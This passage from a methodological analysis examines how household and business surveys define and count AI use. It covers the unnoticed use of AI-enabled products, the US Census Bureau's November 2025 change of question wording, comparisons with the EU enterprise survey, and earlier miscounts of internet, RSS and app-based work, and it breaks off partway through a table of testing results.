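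Gallup (2025) said in a press release that almost two thirds of Americans were unaware of using AI, counting both those who said no and those who were not sure. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* restates the result more loosely, saying that only 36% realised that "these products use AI". The 36% figure comes from the general question, so it doesn't show what people believed about each product. Someone might know that a streaming service uses AI to recommend films and still answer no, because the phrase "AI-enabled product" made them think of ChatGPT.

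The comparison also depends on Gallup's assumption that anyone who opened one of these products used AI. This is reasonable for voice assistants, which have to recognise speech, but weaker for a weather website, where the visitor may just read a forecast that someone else produced, with or without AI.

Counting only voice assistants gives a more cautious estimate. In the past week, 35% of the people who said no and 47% of those who were not sure had used one. Together, these users make up about 24% of all adults and nearly half of everyone who had used an assistant. The survey therefore supports estimates of unnoticed use from about a quarter of adults to more than 60%, depending on which products count.

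Whether the people who said no were wrong depends on how the survey defines use. Nearly all of them were wrong if it includes any use of an AI-enabled product, but most answered correctly if people have to know they are using AI.

### AI answers in search

Search has changed quickly since Gallup's survey, and people now encounter generative AI in search results without looking for it. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track them. That month, 58% made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, while only 13% visited the website of a chatbot or other generative AI tool. Both figures are probably too low, since the data left out mobile apps and most work devices, and the researchers could detect summaries only on Google.

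These logs show that a summary was on the page, but not whether anyone read it. Researchers asked people directly in three surveys. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) draws on a survey of about 12,000 people in Argentina, Britain, Denmark, France, Japan and the United States in June and July 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* draws on a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Gottfried and colleagues asked a similar question in Pew's February 2026 survey.

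| Survey | What people reported | Yes | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and colleagues, six countries | Saw an AI answer in the last week | 54% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | See AI summaries at least sometimes | 65% | 13% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Ever read AI summaries | 60% | 10% |

In the six countries, 54% had seen an AI answer in search, but only 34% had used a standalone tool such as ChatGPT in the last week. In the February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults read AI summaries and 49% used chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. These people will be AI users in a survey that counts reading a summary as use, but not in one that asks only about chatbots.

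The results for France suggest that some people say they have seen AI answers when they have not. As far as Simon and colleagues knew, Google had not yet launched its AI summaries there, and Google had 89% of the French search market. Yet 29% of French respondents said they had seen an AI answer in the last week, and 31% did not know. Some will have seen one on Bing or another search engine. Others probably mistook an ordinary Google result for AI.

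Brookings asked about use instead of exposure, but the two were hard to separate. In June 2025, 57% of 1,163 US adults said they used generative AI for personal purposes, and 74% of those users did so for internet searches or web browsing. Some may have meant asking ChatGPT instead of Google, while others may have meant reading AI-generated answers that Google showed them automatically. Brookings acknowledges that the answers depend on how people interpret "using AI".

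### The argument for counting unnoticed use

The argument for including unnoticed use in an AI usage rate has two premises:

1. Usage statistics should track how far AI is affecting work and daily life.
2. These effects do not depend on whether people know they are using AI.

It follows that a rate limited to knowing use leaves out part of what it should measure.

AI can affect people who don't notice they are using it. A driver who avoids a traffic jam saves the same amount of time whether or not they know the app used AI to predict it. A bookkeeper can process more receipts when software sorts them automatically. Goldschlag warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that workers may not realise that specialised software contains AI, so surveys may underestimate how far it has spread. Websites can also lose visitors when searchers settle for an AI answer, even if they don't notice that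 AI wrote it. In the six-country survey, 28% of people who had seen AI answers said they rarely or never clicked through to the sources.

But some effects of AI use depend on whether people notice it. Many people in Simon and colleagues' survey said they checked AI answers against other sources, especially on health and politics. Someone who does not notice that an answer came from AI has less reason to check it, so the same wrong answer may do them more harm. This is a reason to count unnoticed use separately from knowing use rather than to leave it out.

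A more serious objection is that the combined rate may be too high to be useful. Gallup's 99% has no room to grow and cannot differ much between young and old or rich and poor. An economist studying whether AI was raising productivity would learn almost nothing from it. Lower rates can have a similar problem. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports a survey of 1,189 UK adults from early 2024 in which 73% had used AI in the past month. Predictive text alone accounted for 72%. Only 35% had used a generative AI chatbot, which could double without changing the overall rate much.

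Researchers also have to decide which products contain AI, since respondents can't do this for use they don't notice. Researchers may not know whether a particular navigation app uses AI or whether its latest update changed that. These objections make a single rate for all AI use unattractive. They apply less to separate rates for particular products, though those products can still change over time.

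### The argument for counting only knowing use

The opposing argument also has two premises:

1. People can report only the AI use that they notice.
2. Policymakers need to know who has the skills to use AI and who chooses to use it, and both require awareness.

On this view, surveys should count knowing use and leave the rest to other kinds of data.

The ITU expert group reached this conclusion in August 2025, using the term "conscious use". It reasoned that AI is now part of so many devices, programs and online platforms that people often cannot tell whether they have used it, so asking only about use they are aware of is more feasible for statisticians and clearer for respondents. After consulting policymakers and other data users, it also concluded that data on conscious use would still show how AI is being adopted and where digital divides are emerging. It admitted that the restriction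 is a "natural limitation" on what household surveys can reveal about AI use.

There is good evidence that people have trouble noticing AI. In 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked adults how often they thought they could recognise when they were using it. Only 17% said often or always, while 33% said hardly ever or never. These are people's opinions of their own ability, and someone who misses most of the AI they use cannot know how much they miss. The ONS cautions that people's actual ability may differ.

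Still, the claim that people can report only what they notice is too strong. They can report using a product without knowing that it contains AI, as nearly everyone did in Gallup's survey. A survey can also tell people what to look for. Gottfried and colleagues first asked whether people had a thermostat at home. Those who did read that some models use AI to learn heating and cooling patterns, with Google Nest as an example, and then said whether theirs was one of them. Only 4% of thermostat owners were not sure, compared with 14% in Gallup's general question about AI-enabled products. (Some of those who answered confidently may still have been wrong, of course.)

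The claim about policy is stronger, but it applies only to some policies. A government planning courses on how to use chatbots has little reason to count people who unknowingly follow an AI-generated route. But a regulator worried about companies passing off machines as human support staff is interested in people who use AI without knowing it, and a knowing-use rate excludes them.

Another weakness of measuring only knowing use is that a change of label can raise the rate. Suppose 1,000 people use an email program that suggests how to end their sentences. Nobody thinks of the suggestions as AI, and only 200 of the people also use a chatbot, so the knowing-use rate is 20%. The company then puts the word "AI" next to the suggestions, and 300 of the other 800 people notice. The rate rises to 50%, although neither the software nor the way people use it has changed. A rate that included unnoticed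 use would have been 100% before and after the change.

This problem is built into the ITU group's recommendation. Its concept of knowing use covers people who seek out AI and people who learn that a platform they already use has added it. Labelling an old feature as AI has the same effect on awareness as adding a new AI feature, and companies have good commercial reasons to do it. Chapekis and colleagues found that "AI-powered", "AI-enhanced" and "AI-assisted" were among the more common AI terms on the pages people visited. Marketing may therefore account for part of the rise in usage rates, but the surveys do not show how much.

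Differences in awareness also complicate the group's point about digital divides. In Gallup's survey, 47% of people with a degree said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, compared with 31% of those without, as did 46% of adults under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet almost everyone had used at least one of the six products, so part of these gaps probably reflects who recognises AI rather than who uses it. In the 2023 ONS survey, 55% of adults aged 70 and over said they could hardly ever or never tell when they were using AI, compared with 33% of all adults. A government could attribute the whole gap to a lack of access when part of it is a lack of recognition, which needs a different remedy.

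Knowing use is probably still the better basis for a general question in a household survey, because respondents can try to answer it. The resulting rate should be labelled "knowing use" wherever it appears, so that readers don't mistake it for the share of people whom AI affects. The ITU group partly recognised the need for context when it made awareness of AI its second priority for new survey questions, after use. Its reason was that people may unknowingly use products such as automatic translation.

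### "Chosen to use" in Britain

A stricter standard counts only use that people have chosen, as the British "chosen to use" question does. When the ONS asked it in May 2023, 5% of adults said they had used AI a lot, 45% a little and 50% not at all.

The wording can exclude use people know about as well as unnoticed use. An office worker whose employer requires an AI tool knows about it, and may have become good at it, but did not choose it. Likewise, a customer may have to use a chatbot because their phone company offers no other way to complain. In the same survey, 34% of adults had used an AI chatbot in the past month. Half of these had used one for customer service, as had 63% of chatbot users aged 70 and over. Many of them were presumably seeking a refund or an appointment and were given a chatbot. They could truthfully report using a chatbot and also say they had not chosen to use AI.

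The ONS nevertheless described the 50% as adults who "did not use AI at all" in their day-to-day lives, without mentioning choice. Readers who saw only this summary could reasonably think that half the population had no contact with AI. Asking about choice can cause more trouble at work, where employers often decide which tools people use. Fenton and colleagues asked UK workers how often they had "chosen to use" AI at work in the past month, and 40% said they had never used it.

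Later British surveys worded the question differently, and the results do not form a trend.

| Date | What counted as AI use | Share of adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Had "chosen to use" AI in the past month | 50% |
| February to March 2024 | Had used at least one named type, including predictive text, in the past month | 73% |
| June 2026 | Had "knowingly used" AI in the past twelve months | about 67% |

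Reported AI use jumped in less than a year and then fell while chatbots were spreading, probably because the 2024 survey prompted people to count predictive text. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) avoids some of this difficulty by asking about types of AI separately. Its 2025/26 survey found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the last three months and 54% had used a digital assistant.

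In the ONS's June 2026 figures, 33% of adults had not knowingly used AI in the past twelve months. The share was 18% among people aged 30 to 49 and 66% among those aged 70 and over. Before answering, all respondents read a definition of AI that listed voice assistants, personalised recommendations and the facial recognition that unlocks a phone.

The definition makes "knowingly" harder to apply. Someone may have used face unlock thousands of times over the past year and learned only from the questionnaire that it is AI. They could reasonably answer yes or no unless the question makes clear whether they had to know this when they used it.

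## What counts as use by a business

People who answer a household survey report what they did themselves, but someone who answers for a business has to decide which parts of its work the question covers and whose actions count as the firm's. The BTOS provides the best evidence of how much these decisions matter, because the Census Bureau changed a few words of its question in November 2025 and the reported rate of AI use rose by about 70%.

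### The change of wording

From September 2023, the BTOS question was "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The revised question replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" and kept the two-week reference period. The St. Louis Fed puts the rate of AI use at about 10% in the last weeks of the old wording and 17% at the start of the new one.

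Very little of this rise can be real growth. Allen calculates that the old rate grew by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. Even three months at that pace would add only about one point.

The same behaviour can require different answers to the two questions. A furniture maker that writes its adverts with a chatbot should have answered no in October 2025 and yes in late November. A copywriting agency that uses the same chatbot for the same task should have answered yes both times, because it sells adverts.

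### What the test interviews found

The Census Bureau interviewed businesses about its AI questions in the first half of 2025. Its *Generic Information Collection Request* describes a plan for two rounds of cognitive interviews, with up to 30 interviews in total and no more than 45 minutes for each. The main purpose was to test a new AI supplement to the BTOS, and the interviewers planned to probe the survey's regular questions only lightly.

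The U.S. Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) shows how an interview could uncover AI use that a participant had just denied:

1. The participant said whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or providing services" in January. The interviewer asked how they had reached the answer, whether they would need to consult anyone and "What does Artificial Intelligence mean to you?"
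2. Everyone then saw a list of 14 business functions, such as human resources and accounting, and ticked those in which the business had used AI in the last six months. People who had just said no saw the list too.
3. A later question was about whether employees had used AI to help with any work-related tasks.
4. The next question defined generative AI and named products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. The interviewer asked people who had said no to the previous question whether this one would change their answer.

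In the interviews, some participants thought the question about producing goods or services did not apply to their business. Others answered no and then described using AI in hiring, accounting or research, or in software bundled with something else.

The BTOS form offers only "yes", "no" and "do not know", so a respondent who finds the question irrelevant will probably tick "no". Steinberg and Mesner (2023), in *2024 ABS Cognitive Testing Results*, describe a similar difficulty with questions on topics other than AI in the Annual Business Survey, a longer Census Bureau questionnaire. Their participants wanted to report that some topics did not apply to them, and Steinberg and Mesner recommended adding a "not applicable" option.

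It is less clear that the participants who used AI in hiring or accounting answered wrongly. Whether each answer was a false no depends on what the Census Bureau meant to measure, and accounts of that differ. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Gap* that the bureau's explanation of the change suggests it had always intended to capture more than production. If so, these were false noes. But a later article by the bureau contrasts the old question's focus on production with "simple tasks like drafting emails", and Allen describes the question as an attempt to capture significant use. On either of these accounts, a firm that used AI only to tidy up its job adverts was right to say no.

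Bick and colleagues think the test results support the narrower reading, and this seems right. Participants could answer only the question they were asked, and hiring is not normally part of producing goods or services. Most of these answers seem correct, but the question no longer matched what people wanted to know.

Bundled software is different because a business can use AI in production without noticing, and the new wording does not reveal this use. In *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) give the example of suggested replies in email, and warn that businesses may report such incidental use as no use or as unknown. These errors remain in the published figures because the U.S. Census Bureau does not edit BTOS answers after collecting them, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

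For the interviews, the bureau gave priority to companies that had already reported using AI in the Annual Business Survey, and planned to include only a few others. This was a sensible way to look for firms that use AI but answer no, and the interviews give good reason to think that the old question missed some AI use. But because of this selection, they provide little evidence of how many firms reported using AI when they did not.

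### Different effects on different firms

The new wording raised some industries' rates much more than others'. Among the five large industries for which Allen compared the old and new series, the proportional rise was smallest in professional, scientific and technical services, at 47% (10.6 percentage points), and largest in manufacturing, at 159% (7.5 points). These figures imply that the rate in professional services rose from about 22.6% to about 33.2%.

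| | Old wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Ratio between them | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Professional services firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. An analyst who did not know the question had changed might conclude that manufacturers had started to catch up.

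No single factor can join the two series. The national rate rose by a factor of about 1.7, but multiplying the old industry rates by that factor gives 38% for professional services, which is too high, and 8% for manufacturing, which is too low. Adding seven points to each works better for manufacturing but leaves professional services more than three points too low. Even a separate adjustment for each industry would be reliable only around November 2025, because the balance between production and other uses may have been different in 2023.

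The difference between the industries probably comes from what each one produces. Lawyers, consultants and engineers do much of their work for clients at a desk, so a chatbot that helps draft a client's report is helping to produce the service. Manufacturers produce mostly on the factory floor, while much of their AI may be in the office. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses the BTOS supplement that followed the interviews, and its findings are consistent with this explanation. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common functions.

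The wording also affected comparisons between small and large firms. Dinlersoz and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern in the early BTOS data, with AI use highest among firms with one to four employees and those with 250 or more. They suggest that newer kinds of AI may suit small firms better than older kinds that needed large amounts of data. But Allen found that the smallest firms no longer stood out from others with fewer than 20 employees under the new wording.

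Part of the U-shape was probably an effect of the question, since AI is very unlikely to have stopped being useful to tiny firms within a few weeks. In a firm of two people, most work goes directly into what the firm sells. Larger firms have personnel, marketing and finance departments, whose AI use the old question left out. Bick and colleagues' calculations show the same reversal. Excluding firms with fewer than ten employees lowers the rate under the old question for early 2025 from 7.0% to 6.3%, but raises the rate under the new question for November from 17.3% to 19.4%.

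### The European list of technologies

The EU enterprise survey takes a different approach. Firms see a list of AI technologies and count as users if they tick at least one. The 2025 list had eight items:

- analysis of written language
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or computer code
- recognition of objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
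- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones
- generation of pictures, video or sound

Firms that use AI then answer questions about where they use it, such as in marketing, production, administration, logistics or accounting. Several other features differ from those of the BTOS.

| | BTOS since November 2025 | EU enterprise survey, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI question | One general question with a few examples | Eight technologies to tick |
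| Reference period | Last two weeks | Current use, with no dates |
| Intended respondent | Not specified | Senior IT decision-maker, or the owner or managing director of a smaller firm |
| Firms covered | Employers of any size | Firms with at least ten employees |
| Frequency | Every two weeks | Once a year |

A list can remind respondents of technologies that do not come to mind when they read the words "artificial intelligence", and American evidence suggests that this makes a large difference. The first BTOS supplement on AI, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024, gave firms a long list of technologies, from machine learning to marketing automation. Bick and colleagues report that 8.8% of firms had used at least one of them in production, compared with 5.0% on the ordinary question at the time. The supplement also asked about use over six months instead of two weeks, so the list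 may not explain the whole difference.

Dinlersoz and colleagues describe two other cases. In a survey about 2021, 23% of manufacturing plants reported some form of AI when asked detailed questions, but only 13% counted as users under a stricter definition. In the Annual Business Survey, just under 6% of firms said that in 2017 they had used at least one of five AI-related technologies, such as voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. When a later round asked about AI by name, for 2016 to 2018, the rate was 3.2%. The broader list probably included some systems that few people would call AI, since early voice recognition often followed fixed rules. So a longer list can reduce the number of firms that wrongly answer no, but it can also widen the definition of AI.

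The European list also relies on respondents to recognise AI, since seven of its eight items begin with the words "AI technologies". An office manager whose software reads invoices still has to know that it contains AI before ticking "analysis of written language".

Lists also need updating. In 2025 the EU survey added generating pictures, video and sound, which became the second most common item that year. A firm that used AI only to make pictures would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025. The overall rate rose from 14% to 20% between those years. Bick and colleagues accept that the new item may explain some of the rise, but they point out that AI also got much better at producing images and sound over the same period. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using the overall rate alone.

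### Why the projected American rate was 34%

Bick and colleagues used the European data to estimate what the BTOS would have found in early 2025 if it had covered every business purpose. Their method has three steps:

1. For each European country, take the share of firms that use AI in production and the share that use it for any purpose. The two are closely related, with a correlation of 0.86.
2. Use this relationship to work out what any-purpose rate normally goes with a given production rate.
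3. Apply it to the US production rate of 7%. The result is 34%, about the same as the rate in the Netherlands.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. On average, about five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production, and five times 7% is 35%.

When the BTOS began asking about all business functions in November 2025, it recorded 17%, half the projected rate. Starting the projection from the 10% production rate for October 2025 gives 45.4%, which widens the gap. This second projection is less certain because it assumes the European pattern holds at production rates above those in the European data, where Sweden ranked highest at 9%.

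Firm size explains only part of the gap. Restricting the BTOS to firms with at least ten employees, as the European survey does, reduces the projection to 30.0% and raises the observed rate to 19.4%, leaving a gap of more than ten points. Bick and colleagues suggest that firms report technologies from the European list that they would leave out when answering the general American question. They also note that firms may interpret "the last two weeks" more strictly than current use, and that the European survey is meant to be answered by someone who knows about the firm's technology.

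Respondents who know that they lack the information can change the measured rate only by a limited amount. In late 2025, about 18% of BTOS respondents said yes and 10% or 11% chose "do not know". The BTOS includes the uncertain group in the total when calculating the rate. Studies of the Annual Business Survey exclude such answers, and doing so here would raise the rate to about 20%. If every uncertain firm used AI, the rate would be nearly 29%, still below the projected 34%.

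The "do not know" option cannot identify people who are confident but mistaken. Steinberg and Mesner found that participants often knew only the records for their own role and had to ask colleagues about research and development. One said of a question on patents that they would have to "pawn it off on someone else". People have less reason to ask colleagues when answering a fortnightly survey with mostly simple questions.

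Better-informed respondents would not necessarily make the surveys agree. The EU enterprise survey already targets IT decision-makers, and it found that 26% of German firms used AI, while Yotzov and colleagues' survey of senior executives found that 65% did. For text generation alone, the rates were 9% and 46%. The executive survey weights firms by employment, but Bick and colleagues think this has a modest effect, because removing the weights from the American part of the survey lowers its rate only from 78% to 69%. They suggest the gap may also arise because large firms seem to be overrepresented, at least in the American sample, and because the executives first answer a question about their own AI use. An executive who has just reported asking a chatbot for help may then count that as use by the firm.

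Another possible explanation is that "production" has a broader meaning in the American survey than in the European one, whereas the projection depends on the two being much the same. The European category covers "production or service processes", but the examples that Bick and colleagues reproduce are all industrial, such as maintaining machines, finding defective products, flying drones and assembling goods with robots. A German consultancy that writes reports with AI might not think the category applies to it. An American consultancy could more easily say that it used AI in "producing goods or services", and more than a fifth of professional services firms did say so. If the American category is broader, then a multiplier based on the European one is too large, 34% is too high, and the true any-purpose rate could lie between 17% and 34%.

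### How the wording reversed the transatlantic ranking

The headline rates of AI use for early 2025, about 20% of EU firms and 7% of American firms, are not directly comparable. The European figure covered use for any purpose, while the American figure covered only use in production. About 21% of the European firms that used AI used it in production. The St. Louis Fed article reports that 35% used it for marketing and sales and 31% for organising business processes.

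When Bick and colleagues compared the use of AI in production, the United States moved ahead of the EU. The American rate was still 7%, but the EU rate was 4%, and only Sweden and Austria had higher rates than the United States. American workers were also ahead. In surveys with the same question in seven countries in early 2026, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. The average for the six European countries was 32%, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

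The mismatch had also made American workers seem far ahead of their employers. Several early papers cited the low BTOS rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, which made it hard to explain why so many workers already used it. The St. Louis Fed article concludes that this disconnect was "mostly illusory". In the European countries, where the firm survey covers all purposes, the worker rate was on average only about four percentage points higher than the firm rate.

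Even with the new BTOS wording, a direct comparison would put American firms slightly behind EU firms. Among firms with at least ten employees, the American rate was 19.4% in November 2025, while the EU rate was already 20% in the first quarter of that year. The case for an American lead among firms depends on the production rates and the 34% projection, which are useful for this comparison only if "production" has a similar meaning in the two surveys. The worker surveys are better evidence of an American lead because they used the same wording in every country, but they measure use by workers, and a country's workers could be ahead without its firms being ahead.

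### When only the staff use AI

The new wording includes more kinds of work, but it does not define when an employee's use of AI counts as use by "this business". Suppose the manager of the building firm described earlier knows that the estimator prices jobs with an AI tool, but the firm did not buy the tool or ask anyone to use it. The manager could reasonably say either that the firm uses AI or that only the estimator does.

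The BTOS supplement of late 2025 and early 2026, which about 117,000 businesses answered, measured business use and worker use separately. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses these data to put business use at 18% of firms and worker use at 23%. Some firms had only worker use, and others had only business use. An online shop might run an automated help agent while none of its employees use AI.

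More than 5% of firms must have worker use without business use, because worker use (23%) exceeds business use (18%) by five points and some firms with business use have no worker use. The share of firms with either kind of use must be more than 23%, and it could be as high as 41% if the two groups hardly overlap. A single yes-or-no question cannot distinguish these groups. Some of the five-point difference may come from the reference periods, since the main BTOS question covers two weeks and the draft question about employees covered six months.

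Use was narrow in both cases. Of the firms that used AI in business functions, 57% did so in three or fewer. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported that workers used it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Most writing at work seems to belong to some business function. A clerk who writes to customers is working in customer service, and an assistant who drafts a job advert is working in human resources. Read literally, the new question should therefore count most staff use. The respondents who reported worker use but no business use probably took "this business" to mean the management or the organisation as a whole.

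There is a good argument for the literal reading. A firm works only through people and machines, and software has the same effect on its output whoever chose it. If three clerks prepare all of a firm's invoices with a spreadsheet program they brought from home, it would be odd to say the firm does not use spreadsheets.

The opposite argument is that statistics on firms should record firms' decisions. A company can buy licences, train staff and reorganise work around AI, and these decisions may matter more for its future than a few employees' habits. Counting all staff use would also make the adoption rate less informative. A company of 5,000 people would count as a user if one employee used a free chatbot, so nearly every large company would soon be counted.

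This second argument assumes that "business use" involves some commitment by the firm, which is often untrue. In the first BTOS supplement, half of the firms that used AI had made no organisational changes for it. About a fifth had trained their staff, and a similar share had developed new workflows. A measure that excluded staff use would therefore still include firms that had not reorganised around AI.

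A possible compromise is to count staff use as business use when the employer has provided or approved the tool. Bick and colleagues found that workers were considerably more likely to use AI if their employer encouraged it or supplied the tools, so the employer's role seems to matter. But approval can be hard to identify, because a manager may know that staff use a chatbot and say nothing. In a firm of three people, the owner may be both the manager and the only AI user.

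The better solution is to publish separate rates for business use and worker use, as the supplement did, so that researchers can choose the one that fits their question. The choice could affect their conclusions, because in the supplement the two kinds of use had different relationships with reductions in employment. A combined rate would hide that difference, and a single question lets each respondent decide whether to count both kinds.

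### The case for the old question

The old wording had two advantages over the new one. It was meant to measure AI use that mattered to a firm's output, and by November 2025 it had provided more than two years of comparable data.

When the Census Bureau introduced the question, chatbots had recently made AI easy to try, and a broad question would have counted many experiments of little economic importance. Under the new wording, a bakery that asks a chatbot for a caption counts as a user, just like an insurer that uses AI to assess thousands of claims. An economist studying productivity might prefer a rate that excludes the bakery.

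The old question asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", which restricted where the firm used AI but not how much. A retailer that had automated its entire accounts department could say no, while a designer who had asked a chatbot one question about a client's logo could say yes. This made the question a poor measure of how heavily firms used AI. The Annual Business Survey had measured this more directly by asking firms whether their use was low, moderate or high, with a separate option for those that had only tested it.

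A stronger reason to regret losing the old question is that its wording stayed the same. Dinlersoz and colleagues show that the rate of AI use it measured rose from about 3.5% in September 2023 to nearly 9.5% in May 2025. Even if the question missed much of what firms were doing, the consistent wording makes it likely that AI use in production really grew. A narrow measure can track growth well even when it is a poor guide to the level. It can also support some comparisons, since production use and total use are closely related across European countries.

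However, a continuous series would have become less useful over time if AI was spreading fastest in the work that the question excluded. A firm that introduced AI in marketing in 2024 and in accounting in 2025 could have answered no throughout, so the old series could have shown no change at that firm even as AI became part of its daily work.

Broadening the question was probably right for a survey that people use to find out how many businesses use AI. The main drawback is that the new question replaced the old one in the published series, so anyone estimating the break has to compare answers from different fortnights. Asking some firms the old question and others the new one in the same fortnight would have separated the effect of the wording from real growth in each industry.

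## What surveys of earlier technologies got wrong

Few AI surveys collect the information needed to detect wrong answers. Some surveys of earlier technologies did, by asking about the same behaviour in two ways or recording enough detail to check each "yes". Surveys about the internet and about a web format called RSS found many people who used the technology without knowing it. But in a US government survey about work that people find through apps, about two thirds of those who said yes should have said no.

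### Facebook users who said they were not online

In Indonesia, people told Helani Galpaya, a researcher at the think tank LIRNEasia, in a survey that they did not use the internet, but in focus groups they talked enthusiastically about how much time they spent on Facebook. In Africa, Christoph Stork found what looked like a mistake in the results of a survey for Research ICT Africa. More people said they used Facebook than said they used the internet, by a margin equal to 3% or 4% of mobile phone users.

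Quartz's *Millions of Facebook users have no idea they're using the internet* reports observations of this confusion and a survey that tried to repeat them, at a time when Facebook had about 1.4 billion users. The polling company GeoPoll asked 500 people in Indonesia and 500 in Nigeria by text message whether they had used the internet in the previous 30 days and whether they had used Facebook. The totals showed no sign of a problem, since more people reported using the internet than Facebook. But when Quartz compared each person's two answers, it found that 11% of the Facebook users in Indonesia and 9% in Nigeria had said they did not use the internet.

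The numbers are small, at most 55 people in Indonesia and 45 in Nigeria, and Quartz warned against applying the percentages to either country's whole population. If the Facebook question had no 30-day limit, a few of these people may not have been online in the previous month. But three separate research groups found the same contradiction, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one questionnaire.

Phone companies had given people little reason to connect Facebook with the internet. In India, a data plan that covered only Facebook cost $2.50 a year, while the cheapest full plans cost about $10. In Ghana, the operator Tigo once sold a phone with a big Facebook button in the middle. Someone who bought either had paid for Facebook and might never have needed the word "internet". In both of Quartz's polls, more than half of the Facebook users who said they didn't use the internet also said they never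 followed links out of Facebook, compared with a quarter or less of those who knew they used both.

Pew Research Center's *In some countries, many use the internet without realizing it* (2019) used a broader test in 11 emerging economies in autumn 2018. Pew classed people as "unconscious internet users" if they said they did not use the internet but did use social media, a smartphone or a feature phone (a simpler phone that can still go online). Their share of the population ranged from 5% to 25%, and was lowest in Lebanon and Vietnam and highest in Kenya.

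The upper end of that range is probably too high. Someone who owns a phone that can connect to the internet but only makes calls on it would be right to say they don't use the internet. In South Africa, 14% of all adults said they did not use the internet but had a phone that could connect to it, and owning the phone does not show how many of them were wrong. The evidence of a wrong answer is stronger for people who said they did not use the internet but also reported using social media, or using their phone to apply for jobs.

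Older people in these countries were no more likely than younger ones to be unconscious users, and education made a difference in only three of the 11. Most unconscious users had no computer or tablet at home, so they probably went online mainly by phone. Richer countries had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Pew Research Center, 90% of South Koreans said they used the internet, but the share rose to 97% when it included those who used social media or owned a smartphone. In the United States, adults who said they didn't use the internet but owned a smartphone made up only 2% of the population.

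### RSS feeds on start pages

RSS is a format that websites use to publish lists of their new items, so that readers can follow many sites in one place. In August 2005, the research company Ipsos surveyed 4,038 people about it for Yahoo. Search Engine Watch's *Study* reports that 12% of internet users had heard of RSS and 4% had knowingly used it. Another 27% read RSS feeds on personalised start pages such as My Yahoo without realising it. The usage rate was therefore 4% counting only people who knew they used RSS, or 31% counting everyone who used it.

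Ipsos could not find these users by asking them about RSS. According to Writers Write's *27% Use RSS Without Realizing It*, it asked people who had not heard of RSS, but had a start page that supported it, to pick out the items on their page. If they picked something that Ipsos knew to be an RSS feed, it counted them as users. People had to remember only what was on their screen, and the researchers decided what was RSS. (Yahoo ran one of these start pages and was promoting RSS, so it had a reason to like a high figure.)

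An earlier survey by the Pew Internet project found that 5% of users said they read news and blogs with an RSS reader, close to Yahoo's 4%. The agreement supports both figures as estimates of knowing use, but not of total use, because both left out people who did not know they were using RSS.

Whether the 27% count as a measurement error depends on what the rate is for. Writers Write noted that a survey would probably also find people using HTML, the language of web pages, without realising it, and hardly anyone would want an HTML usage rate. A newspaper deciding whether to publish a feed would want to count all 31%. A company that sold separate programs for reading feeds would care more about the difference between the two figures. Kennedy, in *Yahoo! RSS awareness whitepaper*, took that difference as a sign of a large untapped market.

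### Four questions about app-based work

The overcounting case comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's unemployment rate. In May 2017, it tried to count people who did "electronically mediated work" by adding four questions to a supplement to its monthly household survey. *Electronically mediated work* (BLS, 2018) defines this as short jobs or tasks that people find through a website or app that both connects them with customers and arranges payment.

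An Uber driver meets this definition, and so does someone who labels photos on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Someone who finds work through a Craigslist advert does not, because Craigslist does not handle the payment. A barista whose customers order through the coffee shop's app does not meet it either.

One question covered tasks people did in person, and another covered tasks they did entirely online. Each had a follow-up about whether the work was for a main job, a second job or additional pay. BLS asked only these four questions because it had little time before the survey and did not want to burden respondents.

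BLS does not name companies in its questions, although asking whether people had worked through Uber, Lyft or TaskRabbit would have been easier. This is partly because companies in a new industry may no longer exist when the survey takes place, and updating the names could create a series break. BLS also feared that people would think only of the listed companies, so a driver for a smaller service would say no.

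The survey team decided to describe the work and give examples of tasks. It knew examples carry a similar risk, because people may respond to the example instead of the question, but it expected carefully chosen ones to do more good than harm.

### The tests and the untested revision

*Electronically Mediated Work Question Cognitive Testing* (Kopp and Edgar, 2016) reports how often participants gave wrong answers about themselves when BLS tested draft questions on electronically mediated work. BLS tested the questions on 24 people in its Washington laboratory and on 138 people online, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Interviewers asked the laboratory participants about their work afterwards. The online participants described their jobs and chose from lists of platforms.

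| Test | Type of work in the question | Yes answers | False yes | No answers | False no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | In person | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Laboratory | Online | 2 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Mechanical Turk | In person | 57 | 18 | 81 | 13 |
| Mechanical Turk | Online | 96 | 4 | 42 | 31 |

(On Mechanical Turk, the testers could not classify another 8 of the yes answers about in-person work and 15 of those about online work.)

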